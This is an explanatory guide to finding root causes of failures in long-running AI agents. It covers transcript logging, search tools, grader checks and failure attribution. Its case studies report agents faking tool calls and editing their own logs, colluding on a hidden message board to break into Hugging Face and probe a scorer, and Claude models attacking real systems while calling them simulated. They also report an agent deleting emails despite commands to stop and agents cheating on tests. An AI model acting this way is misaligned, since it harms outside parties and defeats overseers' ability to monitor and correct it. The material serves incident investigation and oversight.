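# Finding the Root Cause of Unexplained Failures in Long-Running AI Agents

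## What a long-running agent consists of and how it can fail

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, together with the software that runs it. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent can search the web, write a file, send an email, read the reply and carry on for hours, or in some deployments for months. When an agent like this fails, or does something nobody asked for, its operators usually have a very long log but no explanation. Finding the root cause means working out what change to the model, the software around it or the information it received would have prevented the failure.

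Project Vend is a well-documented case in which nobody managed this. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that on the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it offered to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes,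 and it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place, where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic wrote that it did not understand what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. It did mention that the agent's instructions described its messages as email when they actually went through the chat service Slack. Anthropic's follow-up on the second phase of the experiment, *Project Vend* (2025), mentions the episode again without explaining it.

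Two later sources offer partial explanations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters by predicting human text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Many of the characters in the training text are human, so the Assistant sometimes talks like one, and the paper includes the blazer among its examples. This helps explain what the agent said, but not why the episode started that afternoon and stopped the next day. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, recall building the first shop in about three days from the code of Vending-Bench, their earlier simulation of a vending business. That code showed the model only a sliding window of recent history. If the shop worked the same way, older messages that contradicted the agent's story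 would have dropped out of the window while its recent claims to be a person remained. This is a guess, and there seems to be no published test of it. The known facts are consistent with a weakness in the software, false statements leading the agent to make more of them, a tendency of the model, or some mixture of these.

### One cycle of an agent

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory. Suppose a customer of the shop asks for a Scottish soft drink. The scaffold assembles the context, which is everything the model will see when it chooses its next action: the standing instructions, a description of the tools, recent messages and perhaps some notes. The model writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought)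 and then requests an action, such as a web search for suppliers. The scaffold reads the request and runs the tool. The tool returns a result, and sometimes it also changes something in the world, such as by placing an order or changing a price. The scaffold adds the result to the history and the cycle starts again.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a feedback loop that can persist for dozens or hundreds of steps. The transcript records the run, and the paper lists four kinds of information in each step: the reasoning, the response or proposed action, the action actually taken, and the resulting observation. It is useful to distinguish the proposed action from the action taken, because the model can request the right action and the scaffold can execute a different one.

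In the usual arrangement the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, do not change during the run. Nor does the model remember earlier steps except through what the scaffold puts in front of it. In symbols, if *h* is the history so far, *S* the scaffold's procedure for building a context and *θ* the weights, then

c = S(h), and the next action a is a random draw from p_θ(a | c).

So a bad action can come from the weights, the content of *c*, the procedure *S* that produced *c*, or an unlucky draw. Things can also go wrong after the draw, when the scaffold carries out the action or the world responds to it.

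### What weeks of running add

Agent deployments that last weeks are no longer rare. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, a shop where an agent called Luna handles hiring, inventory and prices while human attendants serve customers. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini model, has managed a café since mid-April 2026. When Daily Sabah published *Meet Mona*, the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

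A run of this length does not fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. The common remedy is compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) describes a scaffold that waits until the context is nearly full (usually 90 to 95% of the window), asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the old context and continues from the summary. By default, the model that does the task also writes the summary. The summary's content therefore comes from the model, although code sets the timing of compaction and the wording of the summary request. After compaction, an agent can still reread a file it saved to disk, but a rule that a user typed once into the conversation may be lost if the summary omits it.

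The original messages often remain in storage after compaction. According to the documentation for Cloudflare's agent software, compaction summarises older messages without losing the underlying data. The stored history is useful to an investigator, but it can also mislead them because it may contain an instruction that the model could not see when it acted.

Memory files partly work around the context limit. The Vend agent had a note-taking tool because the shop's full history would have been too long for its context window. But notes persist even when they are false, and the agent also recorded the imaginary meeting with security. Anyone relying only on those notes would have found a complete but false explanation of the episode.

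Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that an agent restarted from a saved state can repeat actions it has already carried out, including payments, because restoring the agent does not undo what it did in the outside world. Operators also change the software while the agent is running. During the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic moved the agent, Claudius, from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, rewrote its instructions, added tools and gave it a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash. There was no clean boundary between the phases, so the name "Claudius" covers several different systems.

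A failure can become visible long after the fault that caused it. Wang, Wen and colleagues borrow three terms from engineering: a fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, they placed the original fault at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom followed after a median of 67% of the run's length. An instance of Claude annotated the runs, and many had only a few dozen steps or fewer, so these fractions may not carry over to a deployment of several weeks. In one released transcript that they discuss, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting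 for a reply.

### Three candidate causes, and two more to rule out

A **scaffold bug** is a fault in the software around the model (the harness), or in the serving system that runs the model and returns its output, that makes a sound model fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues found an example in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. The model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone who judged those runs only by their answers would have wrongly blamed a model.

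**Context corruption** is false, missing, stale or misleading content in the context that causes the failure. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines run by agents, describes agents that gave customers false information about their orders. Andon Labs thinks this can happen when the correct information no longer fits in the context window, or when the agent does not use a tool to check. It also says that deception is hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness. In one exchange, an agent running on GPT-5 described a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and kept inventing details when a founder pressed for them. Missing information is a weaker explanation for that exchange, because an agent's context normally lists its tools.

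A **disposition** is a model's tendency, fixed by its weights, to act in a certain way across many situations. Eagerness to please is the obvious candidate in the shops. Andon Labs calls all its agents very sycophantic and reports that they gave discounts against explicit instructions. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems in Project Vend stemmed from training the models to be helpful. The behavior recurred across machines and models, which is decent evidence for a disposition, but one company set up all seven machines, so a shared feature of the scaffold could also contribute.

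The environment may also be at fault, even when the agent reacts oddly. Petersson recounts a Vending-Bench run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up and announced that it was closing the business. The simulation was defective because it had no option to close, so it kept charging a fee of two dollars a day. The agent reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime, and its messages became increasingly frantic because nobody had programmed the FBI to answer.

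The remaining possibility is that the model is not good enough at the task. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. The order alone might only show that nobody had mentioned the missing stove, which would be a gap in the context. But when the staff explained that they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona's plan was still bad even though the relevant fact was now in the context. This looks more like a lack of ability than corruption, and a harmful tendency isn't needed to explain it.

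### What it means to call something a cause

These categories are of little use without a test for membership. A factor is a cause of a failure, in the sense that matters here, if changing only that factor lowers the rate of failure:

effect of F = P(failure | run as it was) − P(failure | same run with only F changed).

If the difference is above zero, F is a cause. The definition uses rates because a model's output is partly random. One successful rerun after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired agent might have succeeded that time too. Huo and colleagues note that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a genuine defect, a sampling artifact, a condition in the environment or an interaction among them.

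After Seymour Cash became its manager, the Vend shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and began to make money. But the models, tools and instructions were also changing, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour. A before-and-after comparison of a live deployment can rarely isolate the effect of a single change.

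The definition also requires choosing what to change the factor to. If an instruction is missing, the investigator can put it back. The choice is harder for a disposition, because swapping in another model changes the agent's abilities along with its tendencies. A lower failure rate after the swap therefore shows that something in the old weights mattered, but doesn't identify what it was.

Several causes can also act together. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an inbox experiment in which an agent was told not to act until the user approved. The agent deleted mail in 30 of 100 sessions after a compaction, and in 13 of 100 when the user restated the rule. Losing the rule was therefore a cause, but not the only one, because 13 sessions still went wrong when it was restated. Nor was losing the rule enough to cause a deletion by itself, since 75 of the 100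 summaries had lost it and only 28 of those sessions ended in a deletion.

Shares of blame for an agent's failures need not add up to 100%. Suppose an agent fails 40% of the time when a rule is missing and the model is also quick to act, and never otherwise. Either restoring the rule or using a more cautious model would reduce the failure rate to zero. The missing rule and the model's quickness to act therefore each account for 100% of the failures. Neither is more responsible than the other, though one may be easier to change.

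The reverse situation is harder to diagnose. Suppose either a missing rule or a stray instruction to be proactive would have been enough to cause the deletion. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so an investigator who tests factors one at a time will conclude that neither is a cause. To find out, the investigator has to change both together.

### A hard case: the model drops the rule, then breaks it

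Suppose a user tells an agent never to delete anything without approval. Days later the context fills up, the model writes a summary that leaves out the rule, and some steps later the agent deletes a folder without approval. Is this failure a bug, a corruption or a disposition?

Investigators first need to check whether the rule was missing from the context when the agent broke it. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes deletion, where compaction removes a constraint, from dilution, where the constraint is still in a long context but has less influence on what the model does. If the rule was still in the context, the summary did not cause the breach.

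If the rule was missing from the context, the context was corrupt, and restoring the rule should lower the rate of deletions. But the model wrote the corrupt summary itself when the scaffold prompted it to, so the investigator still has to find out why the summary lacked the rule.

The root cause is a scaffold bug if the software kept a sound model from preserving the rule. The code may have cut off the start of the history before the model summarised it, or failed to reinsert standing instructions as designed. Repairing the code should then reduce breaches with the same model and the same history. The case is less clear if the code works as designed but the design calls for a summary of only progress and next steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary compaction kept 17% of such constraints on average, while a separate component that extracts them and appends them to the summary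 kept over 90%, with no change to the model. The scaffold is then a cause by the counterfactual test. Whether it has a bug depends on what one may expect of a scaffold, but the term seems fair if several otherwise reliable models lose the rule in the same way.

Context corruption is the better diagnosis when the summary omitted the rule by chance. In that case, new summaries of the same history usually keep the rule, and the agent follows it whenever the rule is in its context.

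A disposition requires a pattern across situations, which could appear in either of the model's two jobs, summarising and acting. When summarising, the model might leave out restrictions across many tasks and differently worded summary requests, while keeping other instructions of similar length and age. When acting, it might delete things without approval even when the rule is clearly visible in its context. Salle and colleagues found that summaries in real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do around six times more often than specifications of what to build. A model that faithfully summarised objectives, progress and next steps would produce much the same imbalance, because compaction generally aims at continuing the task, so the finding doesn't by itself show a disposition to drop restrictions. Varying the summary request would help to separate the two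 explanations. Even a real tendency to drop rules might be carelessness rather than evasion, so further tests are needed to tell whether it is misalignment.

A similar case occurred in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue was using OpenClaw, software for running a personal agent, and had told it to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, then deleted more than 200 emails from her much larger main inbox. Yue said that compaction had lost the instruction. But Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she found in the agent's files, and still did not know whether she had missed one. If she had,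 there may have been two causes. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent also carried on despite repeated commands to stop. Those commands presumably came after the compaction, so the lost instruction cannot by itself explain why they had no effect. Either the scaffold did not deliver them to the model in time, or the model received them and kept deleting.

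## Preserving the evidence and searching the transcripts

Investigators could check whether Yue's commands to stop ever reached the model if they had a copy of the exact text that the scaffold sent at each call. A chat window shows the messages she typed, but not whether or when the scaffold added them to the context. Much of the evidence in these cases can't be recovered after a run, though it is easy to record during one.

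### What to save

At the very least, investigators need the full message history and snapshots of the agent's files. The table lists what a thorough diagnosis requires.

| What to save | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The exact text the model received at each call, including instructions, tool descriptions and summaries | Whether a rule, a false statement or a command to stop was in the context when the model acted |
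| The model's raw output, with its chain of thought and tool requests | What the model tried to do, and the reason it gave |
| The command the scaffold actually ran, and the complete result | Whether the scaffold carried out the request, and what the model could have learned from the reply |
| Versions of the model, scaffold, instructions and tools, with the dates of any changes | Which system failed, and whether the failures began after an update |
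| Sampling settings, such as temperature (how random the output is), reasoning effort and token limits | Whether a rerun gives the model the same chance of failing as the original run |
| Snapshots of the agent's files and notes | What the agent could have looked up, and where a rerun could start |
| The time of each action, compaction, restart and operator message | What happened just before the behaviour changed |

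Logs should include the full error messages from tool results. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) gives an example from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers realised only later that its error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", from which a model could infer that it was being tested. A log that recorded only that an error had occurred would have omitted the path.

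The agent must not be able to alter the record. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from the independent evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. The known cases were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Some agents also edited log files inside their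 own containers (the closed environments where they ran). Those edits did not affect METR's transcripts, which a separate mechanism had recorded.

Most of METR's transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because container resets had wiped it. METR also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a reasonable security measure, but it ruled out every method that requires running the model again. To diagnose such incidents, a developer needs a secure way to keep running the exact version that failed. It may also need that version's training records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

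Live external services are the hardest thing to preserve. A snapshot restores the agent's own files, but the websites, mailboxes and people it interacted with have changed since. An investigator can save every response and play it back, but if the restarted agent makes a request that the original never made, there is no saved response and the investigator has to simulate one. Anthropic used a Claude model to simulate tool results when it reran parts of its own incidents, and acknowledges that such simulations cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment. An odd result in such a rerun may come from the simulated replies rather than the change under test.

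### Searching in stages

Even one run can be too long to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single research task in which the agents generated almost 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 89% of them in work the main agent had delegated to sub-agents. If nobody knows which run contains the failure, the search has to proceed in stages. A filter that takes little compute scans everything, a language model reads what the filter selects, and people then check the most serious cases and build a timeline of each.

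The filter can look for particular words, error codes or unusual lengths. It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it misses whatever its author did not think of. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know why a model had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking exercises. They read some transcripts, saw that the agent sometimes declined to go on, and searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but manual review then found clear refusals with no obvious keyword, since models of different generations refuse in different words. Filters work better for standard errors such as "command not found", which software words the same way each time, so they are more useful for finding faults in the scaffold and the environment than for finding dispositions.

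A search can only find incidents in the transcripts it covers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some of them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found another set with internet access that its AI-run search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026.

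Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A filter selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The chance of finding an incident is a product of three probabilities:

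P(found) = P(in the collection) × P(passes the filter | in the collection) × P(reader flags it | passes the filter).

The original search seems to have missed the January incident because its transcripts were never selected, in which case a better reader would not have helped. Anthropic had chosen transcripts based on which tests it believed had internet access, and a mistaken belief about internet access had allowed the incidents in the first place. The wider search relied on traces in the transcripts themselves, so nobody had to know how each test was configured. Where possible, investigators should select transcripts by their contents rather than by how they think the system was set up.

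Recovering all four known incidents is a good sign, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still recover all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search. Spot checks of the 472 million rejected transcripts couldn't rule out thousands of missed incidents. If people read 100,000 of them at random and found no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 (at 95% confidence), or about 14,000 missed incidents. A better test would be to plant artificial incidents of various kinds in the collection and count how many the search finds. Because the filter looks for internet access, the search also provides little evidence about bad behaviour in tests that are properly closed off from the internet.

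Investigators can also estimate what they are missing by comparing two independent records. METR had the contents of the message board as well as the transcripts. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a random sample of messages and could identify the agents behind only 3 of the 15 about the attack. A larger check by OpenAI put the coverage at roughly 30%. OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts that matched a simple search for the board's location. METR sampled 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93, plus a clear or likely author for six more. METR did not learn that agents had successfully faked tool calls until after it received this larger set.

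For the human stage, Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full, but say that the five turns before and after a moment of interest can be more useful than the whole transcript. They suggest looking at runs that hit a limit and at successes that took suspiciously few steps. In their example, they removed incomplete runs from the database, which makes sense for comparing scores. Someone investigating a failure should keep those runs, because a crash may be the failure they are trying to explain.

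People can also see the evidence and miss its significance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team observed an agent using a message board in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed.

### Building a timeline

Transect is an open-source program that lays out a long run as a timeline, with the model's outputs numbered in order and other events placed alongside them. It takes compactions and operator messages directly from the log. A language model labels the phases of work, and each label links to the passage it describes. The 13-million-token run had 8 compactions and 57 operator messages, and the timeline lets a reviewer check whether a change in the agent's work came just after one of them. If it did, that compaction or message may be the cause, but only a rerun without it can show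 that it was. Pilditch and colleagues warn that the program labels sub-agents by what the main agent asked them to do, which may not be what they did.

When several agents affect one another, an investigator needs the clock time of each action, which output order doesn't give. METR had no times for individual actions, so it estimated them by interpolating between moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for instance in a reply from a web server. When METR withheld about 139,000 known times and estimated them from their neighbours, the median error was about 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. The test favours stretches where known times are close together, so errors elsewhere may be larger. With errors of hours, an investigator can't tell which agent influenced which.

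### Inspect Scout and Docent

Transect builds on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed with Meridian Labs. Scout's basic unit is the scanner, a function that reads part of a transcript and returns a structured result, such as "refusal: yes". Scanners can use pattern matching or a language model. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes seven stages of analysis. The investigator states a broad question, organises the transcripts in a database, reads some of them, narrows the question to signals that a transcript can contain, designs a scanner, validates it, and uses the results. The available scanners can find refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and attempts to call tools that don't exist.

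Dubois and colleagues advise dealing with faults in the environment first when narrowing the question, because these faults can distort any measurement of the model. This is good advice for root-cause work too, because a missing tool can make a capable agent look lazy and is much easier to confirm than laziness.

According to Meridian Labs, *Inspect Scout* can import transcripts from other systems, including Claude Code, handle compaction, and split transcripts that are too long for the reading model. In long runs, splitting can separate an error from its source. If an agent reads a false statement on Monday and acts on it on Thursday, a model that reads only Thursday's portion may wrongly report that the agent made it up.

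The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has used AI-assisted transcript analysis to find and fix cases of models cheating on CAISI's tests. According to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI contributed what it learned to the paper by Dubois and colleagues and advised on Inspect Scout's features. A cheating agent can pass a test, so anyone who diagnoses problems by examining only failed runs will miss these cases.

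Docent, from the research lab Transluce, is a tool for similar work. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to find corrupted tasks, scaffolding problems and unexpected behaviours. *Introducing Analysis Plans* (Transluce, 2026) describes a later feature for writing an investigation down as a series of steps. Some steps are exact database queries, and in others a language model reads the query results. The plan is ordinary code, so another investigator can inspect and rerun it.

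Searching transcripts can help explain why a new model does worse than an old one. Transluce's *Docent Agent* recommends finding the tasks where the score fell, comparing failed and successful runs of the same task, and checking whether the differences account for the gap in scores. People often skip the last step, but a striking difference between two transcripts may not have affected the outcome.

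Transluce applied this to two OpenAI coding models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents perform by typing commands. The newer model, GPT-5.1 Codex, had scored lower than GPT-5 Codex. In a profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce attributes the drop to time-outs, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. The benchmark's instructions don't tell either model about a time limit, so the omission alone can't explain why the newer one timed out more often. It must also have worked more slowly or for longer. Telling it about the limit might still close the gap, but testing this would require a new run with the limit stated in the instructions.

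### How METR inferred a motive

METR wanted to know why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. They might have been looking for answers to their tasks, or for information about how the benchmark scored them. Either motive could explain the attack, so METR examined the agents' reasoning text. It had instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive each agent expressed. Of the 100 agents, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 expressed interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. An attempt to pick each agent's main motive gave about 60% for the scorer and 30% for solutions or transcripts.

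These figures are tentative because METR did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail. METR also notes that the two motives were often hard to separate, since another agent's transcript might also reveal how the scorer worked.

The better evidence is that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answer that the scorer expected. They wrongly thought that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and many were confident that their task was impossible. A stolen answer would have been of little use to these agents, but knowledge of the scorer might have helped them pass. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments so that the others could learn more about the scorer, which an agent interested only in its own answer would have had no reason to do.

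OpenAI reports another figure that does not depend on the agents' accounts of themselves. Its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Their share would have been about 22% if difficulty had made no difference. This suggests that impossible tasks helped cause the incident, though it doesn't show how. Agents with impossible tasks may have become more willing to break rules, or they may have kept running long enough to find the board.

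Reading the transcripts also could not show how much each factor contributed. The impossible tasks were part of the environment, and the requests from other agents were part of the context. One researcher told METR that training agents to collaborate might explain why they went along with those requests, which would make their compliance a disposition. To separate these factors, METR would have had to run the model on solvable tasks, or without the other agents' messages.

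### Why a stated reason is not proof

Reasoning text is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the action. When Anthropic first explained its incidents in a July report, it took Claude's reasoning text at face value. It wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude regularly wrote in its chain of thought. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation in favour of biased reasoning and recklessness, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's statements.

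For the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared the evidence available to the model with what it said it believed. Anthropic showed each tool result, without the preceding context, to separate instances of the same model and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it treated the results as part of a simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question.

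The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the comparison doesn't prove that it secretly knew the truth. The separate instances were answering a direct question, while the original model commented only when the subject came up. They also hadn't read the task instructions, which falsely stated that there was no internet access. The gap may come partly from that statement, which would be context corruption, and partly from a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence.

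Investigators can also question the model afterwards. Anthropic cut the transcript off at various points, inserted a question from a human and collected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. The model may have been more candid in private, or the word "private" may have suggested that there was something to confess. When it admitted possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retreated from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. At least some of these answers were not accurate reports. A model explaining an earlier action works largely from the same transcript as the investigator, and it can produce a plausible reconstruction as an outsider could.

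A narrower check compares the reasoning with the answer that follows it. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner, built on Inspect Scout, that labels the two as consistent or inconsistent. Its instructions distinguish ideas the model only explored from its conclusion and prohibit claims about the model's internal processes. A mismatch is a useful warning, but consistent reasoning may still be unfaithful, because a rationalisation also matches the action it excuses. For example, Mythos 5's statements about a simulation were consistent with carrying on.

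Reasoning text is better evidence of what a model considered than of why it acted. METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then continued. Whatever their reason for continuing, they must have known about the limit, so an investigator can rule out missing or unclear instructions. Reasoning text has flaws, but Anthropic trusts it and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting these two kinds of evidence.

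### Checking the graders

Most of these results depend on language models that read and classify transcripts, and these models make mistakes. METR reports that one of its analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data in an early draft of a figure, and that another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

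Anthropic found the same weakness when it tested new monitors on its incidents. Monitors that read the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A sensible precaution is to grade the actions a second time with the reasoning removed, and to have a person read the transcript if the two grades differ.

When a behaviour is rare, most of the transcripts that even a good grader flags can be false positives. Suppose 100 out of a million transcripts contain an incident, and a grader catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts. It will flag about 10,100 transcripts, of which only 95 contain an incident. METR's search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, and only three to six were genuine.

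The standard way to check a grader is to have people label a sample of transcripts and compare their labels with the grader's. UK AISI says that one annotator is enough for objective questions, such as whether code is valid, while subjective ones may need several. The sample should include transcripts that the grader did not flag, because otherwise it can reveal false alarms but not misses. The grader's findings are easier to check if it cites its evidence. In an example from *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a Claude model reports that an agent copied its answer from a script it was supposed to run, and gives the numbers of the relevant messages, so a person can check the claim in a minute.

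Running the grader several times, or using several different models, costs less than human labelling but does not replace it. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement between graders shows reliability but not validity, which must be checked against the truth, usually an expert's verified judgement. If the graders all accept the same false excuse, they will agree perfectly and still be wrong.

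Human labels also allow an investigator to correct for a grader's errors. If the behaviour's true rate is *p*, and the grader flags a share *s* of real cases and a share *f* of the others, the rate it reports is

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

If a grader flags 80% of true cases (*s* = 0.8) and 10% of the rest (*f* = 0.1), true rates of 50% and 20% in two sets of runs would appear as 45% and 24%. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 21 but keeps its direction. In general, the reported difference is (*s* − *f*) times the true one, so a grader with the same error rates in both sets cannot create a difference where none exists. This is why Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. The argument fails if the change under test also affects the grader. If an investigator adds a line to a transcript saying that the environment is simulated, the grader will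 read that line too, and may become more lenient even if the agent behaves as before.

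## Locating the step where the failure began

Once a grader has flagged a failed run, the investigator has to find where in the run the failure began. Researchers call this task failure attribution. Given a failed transcript, the aim is to name the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. If Y(t) is 1 when the run succeeds after somebody corrects step t and lets the agent continue, and 0 when it still fails, then

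decisive step = the smallest t for which Y(t) = 1.

Strictly, Y should be a success rate, since reruns vary.

Most attribution methods give the transcript to a language model, the judge, and ask it which correction would have worked, without rerunning the agent to check. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading the transcript is not enough to distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. Correcting the step and rerunning the agent would be a better test, but for many old runs only the transcript survives.

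### Benchmarks with short and long transcripts

Work on the problem took shape in 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering questions. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. In the original tests, a judge read the whole transcript, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the original step accuracies as 25.5% for the 126 runs with automatically assembled teams and 8.8% for the 58 runs with hand-built teams, which are much longer.

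The median Who&When transcript has only ten steps, while the 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) have a median length of 145. Travel planning makes up 60% of these runs, and the other tasks include software repair and web navigation. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science looked for the root of each failure, meaning the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error which is not repaired before the run ends. Steps that only carry out, pass on or reveal an existing error don't count. The root came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of runs more than 100 steps followed it.

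In one travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly lodging prices as though they covered both nights. Later budget checks corrected the amount for food and activities but not the lodging total. Someone working backwards from the finished itinerary would pass several steps that used the wrong total before reaching the one that created it.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran five existing methods on both benchmarks with the same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods named the exact step in 30 to 36% of the Who&When runs, but in only 3 to 13% of the LongRCA runs. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so length may not explain the whole gap. But within LongRCA, every method did best on the shortest group of transcripts (63 steps or fewer).

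### Separating inherited errors from new ones

Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA), a method from the same researchers, raises exact-step accuracy on LongRCA from 13.2% to 24.1%. It requires no training and works in two stages.

The first stage gathers steps that may bear on the failure. The software cuts the transcript into consecutive segments and gives each one to a model, along with a few records from just before it. The model summarises the segment and proposes candidate steps. The software then combines the summaries into an outline of the run's subgoals and any conflicts between them. Finally, it ranks the proposed steps and fetches their original text, so the judge does not have to rely on the summaries.

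The second stage checks whether the error in a candidate step came from an earlier instruction. Agents in a team often hand work to one another with written instructions, so when a candidate step belongs to an agent that carries out or checks work, the software finds the last instruction addressed to that agent before the step. If the instruction contained the error and the agent followed it faithfully, the judge should name the instruction as the root. If the instruction was sound and the agent departed from it or added a mistake, the root is the agent's step.

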